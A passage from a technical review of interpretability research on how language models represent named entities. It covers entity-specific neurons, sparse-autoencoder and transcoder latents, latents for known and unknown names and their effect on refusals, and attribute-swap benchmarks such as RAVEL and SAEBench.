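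For each entity, they ran prompts of the form "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's activation a at the last token of the name. Neurons differ greatly in their usual range, so they rescaled each activation using the neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ over 399 general prompts:

z = (a − μ) / σ

They then gave each neuron a stability score for the entity:

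S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

S uses the mean and standard deviation of z over the prompts about that entity, and a tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero. The neuron with the highest S becomes the candidate entity cell. If a neuron has z values of 10 and 12 on two prompts, the mean is 11, the standard deviation is 1 and S is 121. A neuron with values of 4 and 20 has a higher mean, 12, but its standard deviation is 8, so its S is 18.

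Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, which makes the score fragile because two values can easily be close by chance. A neuron with values of 3.00 and 3.02 would have an S of about 906, higher than both of the others, even though it is much less active.

In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top neurons were in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions were the neurons for "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also everyday words. Yona and colleagues point out that the ranking covers all 28 layers, so the architecture doesn't force this result. However, the way neurons are scored may contribute to it. In the first few layers, attention has had little chance to bring in the rest of the prompt, so activations at the name should vary less between "The origin of" and "The role of". Because steadier activations score higher, early neurons would then tend to rank higher. The ranking therefore needs support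 from tests that change a neuron and check the effect on the model's answers.

In the first such test, Yona and colleagues suppressed the neuron by multiplying its activation by a factor that they lowered step by step from 1 to −3. They measured how well the model still recalled facts about the entity. For Barack Obama's neuron, in layer 2, recall fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed, meaning that suppression caused a substantial loss specific to the entity without breaking the model. Neurons for places passed more often than neurons for people (56 of 82, compared with 26 of 48).

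A factor of −3 is a much stronger intervention than ablation, which would only set the neuron's output to zero. It makes the neuron write the opposite of its usual direction at three times the usual strength, which could cancel information about Obama from other neurons. The test is therefore good evidence that the neuron's direction matters much more for Obama than for Trump, but weaker evidence that the model depends on this one neuron in normal use.

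The second test tries to supply the entity when the prompt doesn't name it. Yona and colleagues replaced the name with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at X to an average over many entities. They then changed one neuron's activation to

m + α(v − m)

where m is the neuron's value in the average vector, v is its value when the prompt names the entity, and α is a strength. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. By this standard, the model could answer 109 of 262 questions about the 131 entities when the prompt included the name. On those 109, activating the entity's neuron recovered 63.3% of the answers. The average vector alone recovered 1.8%, and so did activating another entity's neuron. Adding further neurons hardly helped, since 41 of 79 entities passed with one neuron and 42 with several.

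The controls make it hard to explain the result as a general push towards plausible answers. But the 63.3% is probably somewhat high, because Yona and colleagues chose the best α for each entity from nine values between 1 and 200, which they acknowledge is optimistic. At α = 1 the neuron has its natural value, and at α = 200 its value is far outside anything that ordinary text produces. The average vector also helps, since it already encodes that X is some entity.

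### Whether entity cells follow the name

Yona and colleagues repeated the search with variants of three names. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. The acronym and full name of the FBI led to one neuron, and "Paris" in several scripts led to another. They conclude that the neurons represent identity rather than a particular sequence of tokens. Three entities are a small sample for this conclusion, and all three are very well known.

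The results are more mixed in their list of all 200 neurons. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, which passed the suppression test for both. Japan shares one with the Empire of Japan, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured activation at the last token, so these neurons may simply follow that word. But Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons, so names with the same last word don't always share one. Comparing a neuron's effect on Madrid with its effect on Donald Trump wouldn't show whether it follows the last word, so related names like these make better controls than unrelated famous people.

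Outside Qwen2.5 the results are weaker. The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, which suggests that the neurons come from the original training and survive later changes. In the newer Qwen3-8B, the top neurons were again in early layers, but the effects of changing them were less clean. For models from other developers, Yona and colleagues counted the entities whose neuron passed suppression, and how many of these also passed an injection test based on the probability of the right answer:

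| Model | Passed suppression, of 200 | Also passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In the four other families, spelling variants, acronyms and translations led to exactly the same neuron only 30–50% of the time. OLMo's neurons also seem less selective, because suppressing one also affected the control entity. Single neurons with this much influence over one entity may therefore occur only in some models, perhaps because of their training data.

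### Comparing latents with neurons

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found little sign that latents correspond to neurons. They took a random sample of latents from their 1-million-latent dictionary and correlated each one's firing with the activation of every neuron in all preceding layers. For 82% of the latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. They also inspected the most correlated neuron for some latents by hand, and found it had almost nothing in common with the latent. Most neurons in a separate random sample fired in several unrelated contexts.

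A low correlation doesn't rule out entity cells, however. For units that are either on or off, and rarely on, the correlation is roughly the number of tokens on which both fire, divided by the square root of the product of their separate totals. Suppose a latent for Obama fires on 100 tokens in a large body of text, including descriptions and later references, and a neuron fires only at the end of his name, on 25 of those tokens. The correlation is about 25/√(100 × 25), or 0.5. If the neuron also fires on 300 unrelated tokens, the correlation drops to about 25/√(100 × 325), or 0.14. The latent would then count among the 82%, although suppressing the neuron might make the model much worse at recalling facts about Obama.

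The two studies also searched in opposite directions. Templeton and colleagues started from random latents, most of which presumably don't stand for famous entities, and checked whether any neuron behaved like them. Yona and colleagues started from famous entities and picked the highest-scoring of half a million neurons for each. Their score compares a neuron's activation on the entity with its activation on general prompts, so it measures something like recall. It doesn't measure precision, which would require checking what else makes the neuron fire.

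Transcoder latents can be compared with neurons more directly, because both read the input of one MLP layer and write to its output. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They counted a latent as a copy of a neuron if the latent's encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 to that neuron's input and output directions. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, copies made up 8.9% of the latents but 63.8% of all firings. In the 27-billion-parameter version, they made up 37.1% of latents and 82.8% of firings.

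We can probably learn little about entity latents from these figures. The copies fire more than ten times as often as other latents on average, whereas a latent for one person fires only when that person comes up. Most entity latents are therefore probably among the other latents, which Shabalin and Piotrowski found much less reproducible. They trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Two transcoders with about a million latents each shared only around 22,000, and nearly half of those were copies of neurons. An entity latent found in one transcoder may well be missing after retraining, so it is worth looking for it in a second training run before treating it as part of how the model works.

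Yona and colleagues found their entity cells in early layers, but copies of neurons are close to absent there and common only from the middle of the model onwards. Another experiment by Shabalin and Piotrowski suggests how these findings can both be right. They took 1,500 two-word phrases such as "social security" and, for each one, found the single unit in layers 0 to 5 that best distinguished the phrase from texts containing only one of its words. They then checked whether the text that activated this unit most strongly contained the phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the phrases using transcoder latents and 0.0% using neurons. In Qwen3 4B, the figures were 21.7% and 0.6%.

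The neurons still distinguished the phrases fairly well. In Gemma 3 4B, the best neuron in each early layer scored between 0.85 and 0.89 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A neuron can therefore be reliably more active on a phrase while firing most strongly on something else. An entity cell could be such a neuron, with a large effect on the model's recall of facts about Obama but also several unrelated uses. A transcoder would tend to split these uses into separate latents, none of which would need to match the neuron closely. Multi-word names have much in common with two-word phrases, but the experiment didn't test famous people or places.

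The gap between the two Qwen3 4B figures also partly reflects how the researchers trained the transcoder. With a standard TopK transcoder, the share of phrases was only 2.6%. The higher figure came from a nested design that also trains smaller portions of the dictionary to work on their own.

Where researchers read the activations also matters. A neuron in layer 2 makes one contribution at one token, whereas an SAE halfway through the model takes in everything the earlier layers have added, including information from earlier in the text. That is why the Golden Gate Bridge latent can fire on a description or a picture, without any single early neuron having to fire in all these cases. The neuron might start the recognition of a name and the latent might represent the result, in which case their activations would match only at the name.

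Results also differ between models. In the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which several of these studies used, copies of neurons account for about 60% of transcoder firings. Yet only five of the 200 entities had an early neuron that passed both of Yona and colleagues' tests, while Louapre found Eiffel Tower latents in every layer that had a dictionary. Dictionaries therefore seem better than neurons for finding entities in this model, although Louapre measured mentions of the tower, not recall of facts about it. This may not hold for models with many more neurons. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLPs in each layer and uses only a few of them per token. Its neurons passed the phrase test for 20.1% of phrases, close to the result for the better Qwen3 transcoder.

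The most direct test would use Qwen2.5-7B, where the evidence for entity cells is strongest. A researcher could list everything that activates the Obama neuron in layer 2, train a transcoder on the same layer, and compare the neuron's directions with those of any Obama latent. If the directions nearly match and the neuron fires on little else, the dictionary adds nothing for this entity. If the neuron also fires on unrelated names and the latent doesn't, the dictionary has separated Obama from the neuron's other uses.

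## Latents for categories and for whether a name is recognised

A name can activate latents that it shares with many other names, as well as any latent of its own. Some shared latents stand for an ordinary category, such as tourist attractions. Others fire on names that the model can recall facts about, whether the name belongs to a basketball player, a city or a song, and their counterparts fire on names that it can't recall facts about.

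### What category latents fire on

The smallest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained for Claude 3 Sonnet has a latent for tourist attractions. It fires on the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower, the Tower of Pisa and the Sistine Chapel, and its strongest examples include the pyramids, the Alamo and the San Diego Zoo. The latent is unlikely to be responding to surface form, because no single word appears in all these names. A zoo and a chapel also have little in common except that people travel to see them.

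Another latent in the same dictionary fires on transit infrastructure. It responds to both ordinary words such as "tunnels" and names such as the Transbay Tube, a rail tunnel under San Francisco Bay. It also fires on wormholes, and weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for a part. The label "transit infrastructure" may therefore be too narrow, and the latent may respond to something more like a passage from one place to another. When Templeton and colleagues held the latent at five times its maximum activation, Claude mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

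Claude 3 Opus rated the strong firings of both latents as highly consistent with their labels, so their precision seems good, but their recall is unknown. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, scored latents by F1, which combines precision and recall, on labelled lists that included cities grouped by location and organisms grouped by biological classification. For each group, they picked the latent and firing threshold with the best F1 on one part of the list, then scored that choice on the rest. Average scores were highest in their two largest dictionaries, of about 65,000 and 131,000 latents, for both broad and narrow groups.

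These dictionaries are for embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, so the results may not carry over to the last token of a name. In them, though, a category latent and an entity latent can fire together. In the largest dictionary for Google's gemini-embedding-2, Peng and colleagues found chains such as music, jazz and John Coltrane, in which a broader latent tends to fire when the narrower one does. In other dictionaries the broader latent often fails to fire, which a later section covers.

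Picking the best latent for a list can also mislead. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) picked the best latent for each of many labelled datasets, from a dictionary of about 131,000, and had GPT-4o describe each one. For a dataset on whether a historical figure is male, the selected latent fired on references to women. It classifies the names well because it stays off for men, but it isn't a latent for men. Some of the other selected latents had wrong descriptions, and some appeared unrelated to the meaning of their dataset. A good score on a list is therefore a reason to check what else activates the latent.

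### Replacing the category of a name

If some latents carry an entity's category, copying their values from one name to another should change how the model classifies the second entity but leave other facts about it unchanged. Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, using Qwen3-8B and 1,099 entities from 54 classes. For example, copying the category from Australia to Amsterdam should make the model complete "Amsterdam is an instance of" with "country" instead of "city", but still place Amsterdam in the Netherlands.

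They trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors at the subject token and fitted a classifier to find the latents that best predicted the category. They then copied the firing strengths of these latents from one name to the other and passed the decoder's output to the rest of the model. They compared this with a method that uses no dictionary, called distributed alignment search, which learns a set of directions by training directly on whether the swap succeeds. The best results on new entities were:

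| Method | Layer, of 36 | Category changed | Other facts kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 13 | 47% | 35% | 0.41 |
| Learned directions | 17 | 59% | 58% | 0.58 |

The averages look less impressive when compared with no intervention, which would score about 0.5. The researchers used only prompts that the model already answered correctly, so leaving the vector alone would keep all the other facts and change almost no categories. The SAE swap scored below this baseline at every layer.

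Much of the damage probably comes from the reconstruction rather than the choice of latents. In late layers, swaps of any kind have little effect on the category, so a harmless SAE swap there would score about 0.5 by doing nothing. The SAE swaps never reached that score, which suggests that facts are lost when the decoder's output replaces the real vector. The best SAE had only 8,192 latents for vectors of 4,096 numbers, which is very small compared with the dictionaries for Claude. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well category latents in a large dictionary would do.

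The learned directions show more clearly which categories the model can separate from other facts. Zhang and colleagues got their highest average, 0.67, by swapping directions in four neighbouring layers at once. With a similar four-layer method, airports, countries, currencies and universities were among the easier classes, while bodies of water, foods and materials were among the harder ones. Tourist attractions worked better as the class being replaced than as the replacement. This may be because a tourist attraction is nearly always also something else, such as a tower or a park, so copying its vector brings in a second category.

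Swaps had little effect on the category in the earliest layers and had the most effect in the middle layers or somewhat later. The neurons that Yona and colleagues singled out for particular entities in the same model were in early layers. This fits the idea that the model identifies an entity first and its category becomes usable later, although the two studies used quite different tests.

### Names that the model knows

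The broadest grouping found on subject tokens cuts across these classes. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for latents that separate names the model knows from names it doesn't. They used four types of entity from the database Wikidata:

| Type | Number | Facts asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 7,487 | birthplace, date of birth, teams |
| Films | 10,895 | director, screenwriter, release date, genre, length, cast |
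| Cities | 7,904 | country, population, elevation, coordinates |
| Songs | 8,448 | artist, album, year, genre |

Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded entities with exactly one right answer. The rule is reasonable but, as they acknowledge, imprecise, because a model can guess a song's genre from its title or fail on the particular facts they chose.

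They then ran Gemma 2 2B on prompts containing these names and recorded which latents fired on the last token of each name. The dictionaries were ready-made SAEs for every layer. For each latent they computed a separation score:

s(known) = f(known) − f(unknown)

A latent's score for detecting known names is f(known) − f(unknown), where f(known) is the share of known names on which it fires and f(unknown) is the share of unknown names on which it fires. Its score for detecting unknown names is f(unknown) − f(known). A latent that fires on 80% of known names and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.7 for detecting known names. A latent that fires on every name scores 0 on both.

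The first share is the latent's recall and the second is its false alarm rate. Its precision depends on both shares and on how common known names are. With equal numbers of known and unknown names, the latent in the example would have a precision of 89%. If only one name in ten were known, its precision would fall to 47%, but its separation score would stay the same.

A high overall score could come from a latent that works only for films. To find latents that work for everything, Ferrando and colleagues computed the score separately for each entity type t, took the lowest of the four, and chose the latent for which this minimum was highest:

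known-entity latent = the latent with the largest minₜ s(known, t)

A latent with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has a minimum of 0.1, so it would rank below one that scores 0.6 for every type. They did the same for unknown names, and excluded any latent that fired on more than 2% of random tokens, because such a latent could hardly be specific to names.

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the scores of the best latents rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The minimum score across the four types followed a similar pattern, so the latents that work for all four are also in the middle layers. Latents in earlier layers were more specialised and separated the names less well. The same trends held in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

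The chosen known-entity latent fires on LeBron James, San Francisco, the film *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity latent fires on Wilson Brown (an invented player), Anthon, "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". As a further check, Ferrando and colleagues used 283 songs released after the models' training data ends:

| Share of the new songs on which it fired | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
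|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity latent | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| Unknown-entity latent | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The difference is in the expected direction for all three, but the Gemma latents for unknown names missed nearly half the songs. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the titles activated neither latent, so if one latent doesn't fire, it doesn't follow that the other did. Some of the misses may be titles made of common phrases or shared with older songs.

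### Changing the recognition latents

Gemma 2 2B also has a chat version, which developers trained further to follow instructions and decline some questions it can't answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked it 100 questions about unknown entities and counted refusals, such as replies that it has no access to the information. They then added the direction of one latent, scaled to about twice the length of a typical activation vector, at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's question. Adding a vector that large might cause refusals whatever its direction, so they used the average of ten random latents, at the same layer and strength, as a baseline.

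Adding the unknown-entity latent raised refusals to almost 100% for all four entity types. It also made the model decline to answer about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity latent reduced refusals slightly and in one case led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown. The dictionaries came from the base model, before chat training, so the chat model seems to use a distinction already present in the base model for a new purpose.

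The effect of steering depends on its strength. Without steering, the model gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player whose name it doesn't recognise. At strengths of 200 to 400, it answered that it had no information. At 500, it described him as a professional soccer player, and by 800 it had changed his name to Barnhart.

Steering shows that the direction can cause refusals. To test whether the model needs it, Ferrando and colleagues removed it from the weights. Every matrix that writes to the residual stream consists of rows w, and they replaced each row with

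w − (w · d) d

where d is the latent's direction, scaled to length 1. After this change no layer can write anything along d. Refusals about unknown entities fell sharply, which is stronger evidence than steering because nothing had pushed the activations outside their normal range.

The results were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama already refused most questions about unknown entities, so adding the unknown-entity latent was more informative on questions about known entities, where it increased refusals. Removing that latent's direction from the weights reduced refusals, but adding the known-entity latent did not.

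In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) later had more success in that direction without using a dictionary, by adding or subtracting a single familiarity vector at layer 30 of Gemma-4-12B. Steering towards unfamiliarity raised refusals on well-known Polish names from 24% to 100%, while steering towards familiarity lowered refusals on unknown names from 73% to 0%. Since steering changed refusals both ways in Gemma-4-12B, the weak effect of Ferrando and colleagues' known-entity latent may be a limitation of that latent or of the smaller models.

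Ferrando and colleagues also studied how the latents affect the model's attempts to recall facts. Some attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) copy facts from the name's last token to the end of the prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, two such heads copy "Clippers" and "NBA" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, and "reggae" for the song "Boombastic". These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity latent reduced this attention even when the name was known, and adding the known-entity latent increased it.

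To check that this wasn't a side effect of steering in general, they compared each latent with ten random ones over 100 prompts. The table gives the number of random latents that it beat by a statistically significant margin:

| Model | Known-entity latent, raising attention | Unknown-entity latent, lowering attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
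| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The failure in Gemma 2 9B concerns only the top-ranked latent, because the second-ranked one beat nine of ten. The minimum separation score measures when a latent fires, so the latent with the highest score does not necessarily have the greatest effect.

The latents had less influence when Gemma 2 2B was asked whether it was sure it knew an entity. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering moved the balance between "yes" and "no" in the expected direction, but steering with the known-entity latent moved it only slightly.

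### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents to find related latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They compared attribution graphs for a question about which sport a person plays. The model answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan, but apologised and declined to answer for Michael Batkin, an invented name.

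On the Batkin prompt, one group of latents pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group that the researchers labelled "can't answer" outweighed it. Latents that fire on almost any conversation between a user and the assistant activate the "can't answer" group, so declining appears to be the default. Latents for unfamiliar names also activate this group. They receive input from the separate tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a general latent for first names, which suggests that they too are on by default whenever a name appears.

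On the Jordan prompt, the "can't answer" latents were inactive or weaker. Latents specific to Michael Jordan activated more general ones for known entities and known answers, and these inhibited the "can't answer" group. In this account, a recognised name switches off a refusal that would otherwise happen. An invented name leaves the refusal in place, so no separate detector for invented names is needed.

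Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing the latents. Activating the known-answer latents on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name latents was not enough to make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan, and the interventions needed strengths well above the latents' natural values. They conclude that the graph captures only part of the mechanism.

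By contrast, Ferrando and colleagues got nearly complete refusals by adding one unknown-entity latent. The difference may come from the models or from the kind of dictionary, since other layers can offset what a single transcoder latent adds.

A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, tried to reproduce the Jordan result in the base version of Gemma 2 2B with transcoders. Activating 4,697 latents that fired for Jordan but not Batkin, at twice their normal strength, raised the probability of "basketball" for Batkin from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the top answer. At five times normal strength, the probability fell to 1.6%. These latents presumably include some for basketball itself, so the rise is weak evidence about recognition.

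The post also found 106 latents that fired for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the invented names. Ablating them lowered the probability of the right answer by only 1.8%, while ablating 535 random latents lowered it by 7.0%, and the post concludes that the shared latents are not specific to recognition. But the random set was five times as large, and the shared latents had slightly more effect per latent removed. The base model also does not tend to refuse, so the test did not cover the output that such latents mainly control in Claude.

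### Knowledge, fame or a familiar string

A latent that separates known names from unknown ones might track whether the model can recall facts, how famous the entity is, or just whether the model has often seen that string of tokens. The labels that Ferrando and colleagues used can't separate these explanations, because the names a model knows two facts about are mostly famous, and famous names are frequent strings. In one of their examples, the unknown-entity latent fires on "Michael Joordan", although a model could well work out who is meant, which is some evidence for the string explanation.

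They tested a simple version of this explanation, that the latents only reflect how predictable the name's tokens are, since "Jordan" is easy to predict after "Michael" but the end of an invented name is not. On general web text, the correlation between the latents' firing and the predicted probability of the current token was at most 0.067 across the three models. They take this as evidence against the explanation.

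The correlation is a weak test because the latents fire so rarely. For a latent that is simply on or off, it equals

D × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of tokens on which the latent fires, and D is how much more predictable those tokens are than the rest, in standard deviations. The known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B fires on 0.6% of tokens. A correlation of 0.067 then means a D of about 0.9, which is a considerable difference. Predictability can't be the whole explanation, since far more than 0.6% of tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict. The unknown-entity latent is better evidence, because its correlation in that model was zero.

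Lindsey and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gave a famous one that he didn't write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer latents from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, none of the known-answer latents were active and the model declined without any intervention. The latents thus seem to have responded to Karpathy's name and not to whether the model knew his papers.

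Brzezinka tested familiarity on a larger scale, using the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, and 240 invented names of similar token length. The real names covered the full range of popularity, measured by views of their Polish Wikipedia pages. For each of twelve chat models, Brzezinka trained a probe to tell popular names from invented ones, then checked whether the probe's score also rose with popularity among the real names. The probe read the last token of the question, not of the name, so the results are only indirect evidence about the recognition latents.

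In Bielik-11B, a model trained mainly for Polish, the rank correlation between the score and page views was 0.57. In Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B it was about 0.1, although their probes still separated real names from invented ones. The amount of Polish in training appears to explain the difference. The correlation rose from 0.10 in Mistral-NeMo-12B to 0.28 in PLLuM-12B, a version of the same model trained further on Polish text. So the internal signal depends on the model's training text, and a name's fame matters only as far as that text reflects it.

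Recognising a name didn't guarantee that a model could answer questions about it. Bielik-11B answered correctly 6% of the time for the least popular names and 68% for the most popular. Qwen3-14B was correct only 16% of the time even for the most popular names, although its internal state distinguished them from invented ones. In both models, the familiarity score still helped predict errors after Brzezinka accounted for popularity and subject area, so it contains some information about what the model knows.

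An earlier paper by Brzezinka, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), tried to predict errors about 42 well-known athletes from a related signal, based on how widely activity spreads across a layer, but mostly failed. The signal can show that the invented name "Roman Lewandowicz" is unfamiliar to a model, but not whether the model is about to credit the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a title he never won.

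Whether an answer will be right depends on the question as well as the name, so a latent on the name alone cannot determine it. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also searched for latents at the token just before the chat model's reply, when the model has processed the whole question. The best of these in Gemma 2B, the predecessor of Gemma 2 2B, fires in ordinary text on phrases such as "remains under investigation", said of a cause. When one answer was correct and another wrong, the latent's firing strength identified the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

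## Latents for single attributes

A model that recognises "Paris" can usually complete sentences about the city's country, continent and language. A dictionary might represent these facts with separate latents for France, Europe and French, each of which would also fire on other names, or one latent for Paris could carry all three facts. The sparsity penalty favours the single latent for names that come up often, because one active latent adds less to the penalty than three. A dictionary may therefore lack attribute latents even if the model stores the attributes separately.

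A latent's label is not enough to tell whether the latent affects one attribute or several. A latent labelled "France" that fires on "Paris" might affect only the model's answers about the country, or also those about the language and the continent. Researchers test this by swapping latents between two names and checking which answers change.

### Exchanging one fact between two names

Suppose the goal is to move Paris to Japan without changing its language. A researcher runs the model on one sentence about Paris and one about Tokyo, and encodes the vector at the last token of each name. In an invented dictionary with five relevant latents, the firing strengths might be:

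| Latent | Paris | Tokyo | Paris after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| French language | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Japanese language | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Capital cities | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researcher copies the values of the France and Japan latents from Tokyo to Paris and leaves the other latents unchanged. The decoder turns the last column into a vector, which replaces the original vector at "Paris". If the labels are right, the model will complete "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan" but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

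Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a dataset for this test and defined three scores for each attribute:

- Cause is the share of swaps after which the model gives the second name's value for the attribute that should change.
- Isolation is the share of swaps after which the model still gives the first name's value for an attribute that should stay the same, averaged over all such attributes.
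- The disentangle score is the average of cause and isolation.

Suppose that swapping the country latents changes the country for 80 of 100 pairs of cities, but leaves the language unchanged for only 60 and the continent unchanged for 70. The cause score is then 0.80, the isolation score is 0.65 and the disentangle score is 0.725.

As with the category swaps, swapping nothing scores 0.5, here from a cause of 0 and an isolation of 1. Swapping everything gives a cause near 1 and an isolation near 0. If each city had a single latent that carried all its facts, the only options would be to swap all the facts or none. The test also allows researchers to swap a set of latents, so a high score doesn't mean that any one latent represents France.

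### Cities and Nobel laureates in Llama 2

Huang and colleagues ran the test on Llama 2 7B with 2,800 cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, which they chose because the model was usually right about them. They trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 latents on Wikipedia sentences that mention such entities. For each attribute, they then trained a classifier to predict it from the latents, with a penalty that kept most weights at zero, and selected the latents with large weights.

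They compared these latents with directions learned from labelled examples. The best supervised method was a version of distributed alignment search, which also appeared in the category swaps above. This version is trained to change the target attribute while keeping the others the same. On entities outside the training data, the average disentangle score was 48.6% for SAE latents and 60.1% for the supervised method. On familiar entities with new prompts, the scores were 46.8% and 65.6%. Leaving the model unchanged would give about the same score as the SAE latents.

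The results for individual attributes, again on new entities, show how the latents failed:

| Attribute | SAE: cause | SAE: isolation | Supervised: cause | Supervised: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's country | 70.0% | 40.4% | 65.6% | 82.7% |
| City's continent | 15.2% | 82.5% | 69.2% | 92.1% |
| City's language | 5.0% | 91.8% | 51.7% | 86.4% |
| Laureate's field | 54.0% | 43.4% | 58.0% | 86.9% |
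| Laureate's gender | 63.7% | 71.3% | 78.0% | 93.4% |

The country latents changed the country slightly more often than the supervised directions did, but they usually changed other facts as well. The table gives the latents with the best disentangle score, and for language those latents hardly changed anything. Gender had the highest disentangle score of any attribute for the SAE, so it comes closest to having latents of its own.

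This was a hard test for the SAEs, which were small and trained on a narrow range of text. The classifier may also have picked the wrong latents, since the latents that predict a city's country may not be the ones the model uses to answer a question about the country.

### Country and continent in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, chose latents by their effect on the model's answers. They gave each latent a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its value comes from the second name. Training adjusts these numbers to produce the right answers after a swap and gradually pushes them to 0 or 1, which gives a mask of the latents to swap.

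They used 40 cities with one-token names whose country and continent GPT-2 small knew. Pairing every city with every city gives 1,600 swaps for the country and 1,600 for the continent, or 3,200 in total, of which they kept 20% for the final test. They compared four public dictionaries with a baseline and a ceiling. The baseline applies the mask directly to the 768 entries of the activation vector, which they call neurons, and the ceiling is distributed alignment search. For swaps in layer 1 that should change the country and keep the continent, they found:

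| What they swapped | Country changed | Continent kept | Disentangle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector entries (baseline) | 96% | 46% | 71% |
| OpenAI's TopK dictionary | 95% | 51% | 73% |
| Apollo dictionary, second version | 86% | 33% | 59% |
| Apollo dictionary, first version | 84% | 24% | 54% |
| Bloom's dictionary | 49% | 36% | 43% |
| Supervised directions (ceiling) | 94% | 93% | 94% |

Only the OpenAI dictionary matched the baseline. In layer 5 it scored 70%, slightly below the baseline's 73%, and the ceiling was again 94%.

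Even the baseline may not really separate country from continent. Its country mask swapped 89% of the vector's entries, yet the continent stayed the same in 46% of cases, probably because many of the 40 cities share a continent. Its continent mask swapped only 12% of the entries, kept the country 97% of the time and produced the right continent 48% of the time. Swapping the whole vector in the first case and nothing in the second would give roughly the same results. If the baseline doesn't separate the two facts, a score of about 70% here is equivalent to 50% on a set where no two cities share a continent, and the OpenAI dictionary barely separated them either.

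A dictionary can't have a working latent for a fact that its reconstruction leaves out, and some facts were missing before any latents were swapped. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the vector at the city's name in layer 1 with its unaltered reconstruction, the model still gave the right answer for 95% of the facts with the OpenAI dictionary, but only about half with Bloom's.

### Larger dictionaries for Gemma 2

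In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made the RAVEL test part of a benchmark and trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven types, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. Their main results are for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The attributes are a city's country, continent and language, and a Nobel laureate's country of birth, field and gender. They trained each mask on 7,000 examples and tested it on 3,000 others. A supervised method reached a disentangle score of 0.87, which serves as the ceiling.

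The original SAE design, with ReLU and a sparsity penalty, did worst on RAVEL, and the nested Matryoshka design did best. On tests of whether dictionaries keep concepts separate, most types of SAE scored worse at larger sizes. Karvonen and colleagues suspect feature splitting is the reason.

The RAVEL scores were highest when more than 400 latents were active per token, although researchers typically aim for 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a sparser description forces several concepts into one latent, which matches the argument about the sparsity penalty. This is a problem for anyone who wants to read facts off a list of latents, because the short lists that are easiest to read are the least likely to have separate latents for separate facts.

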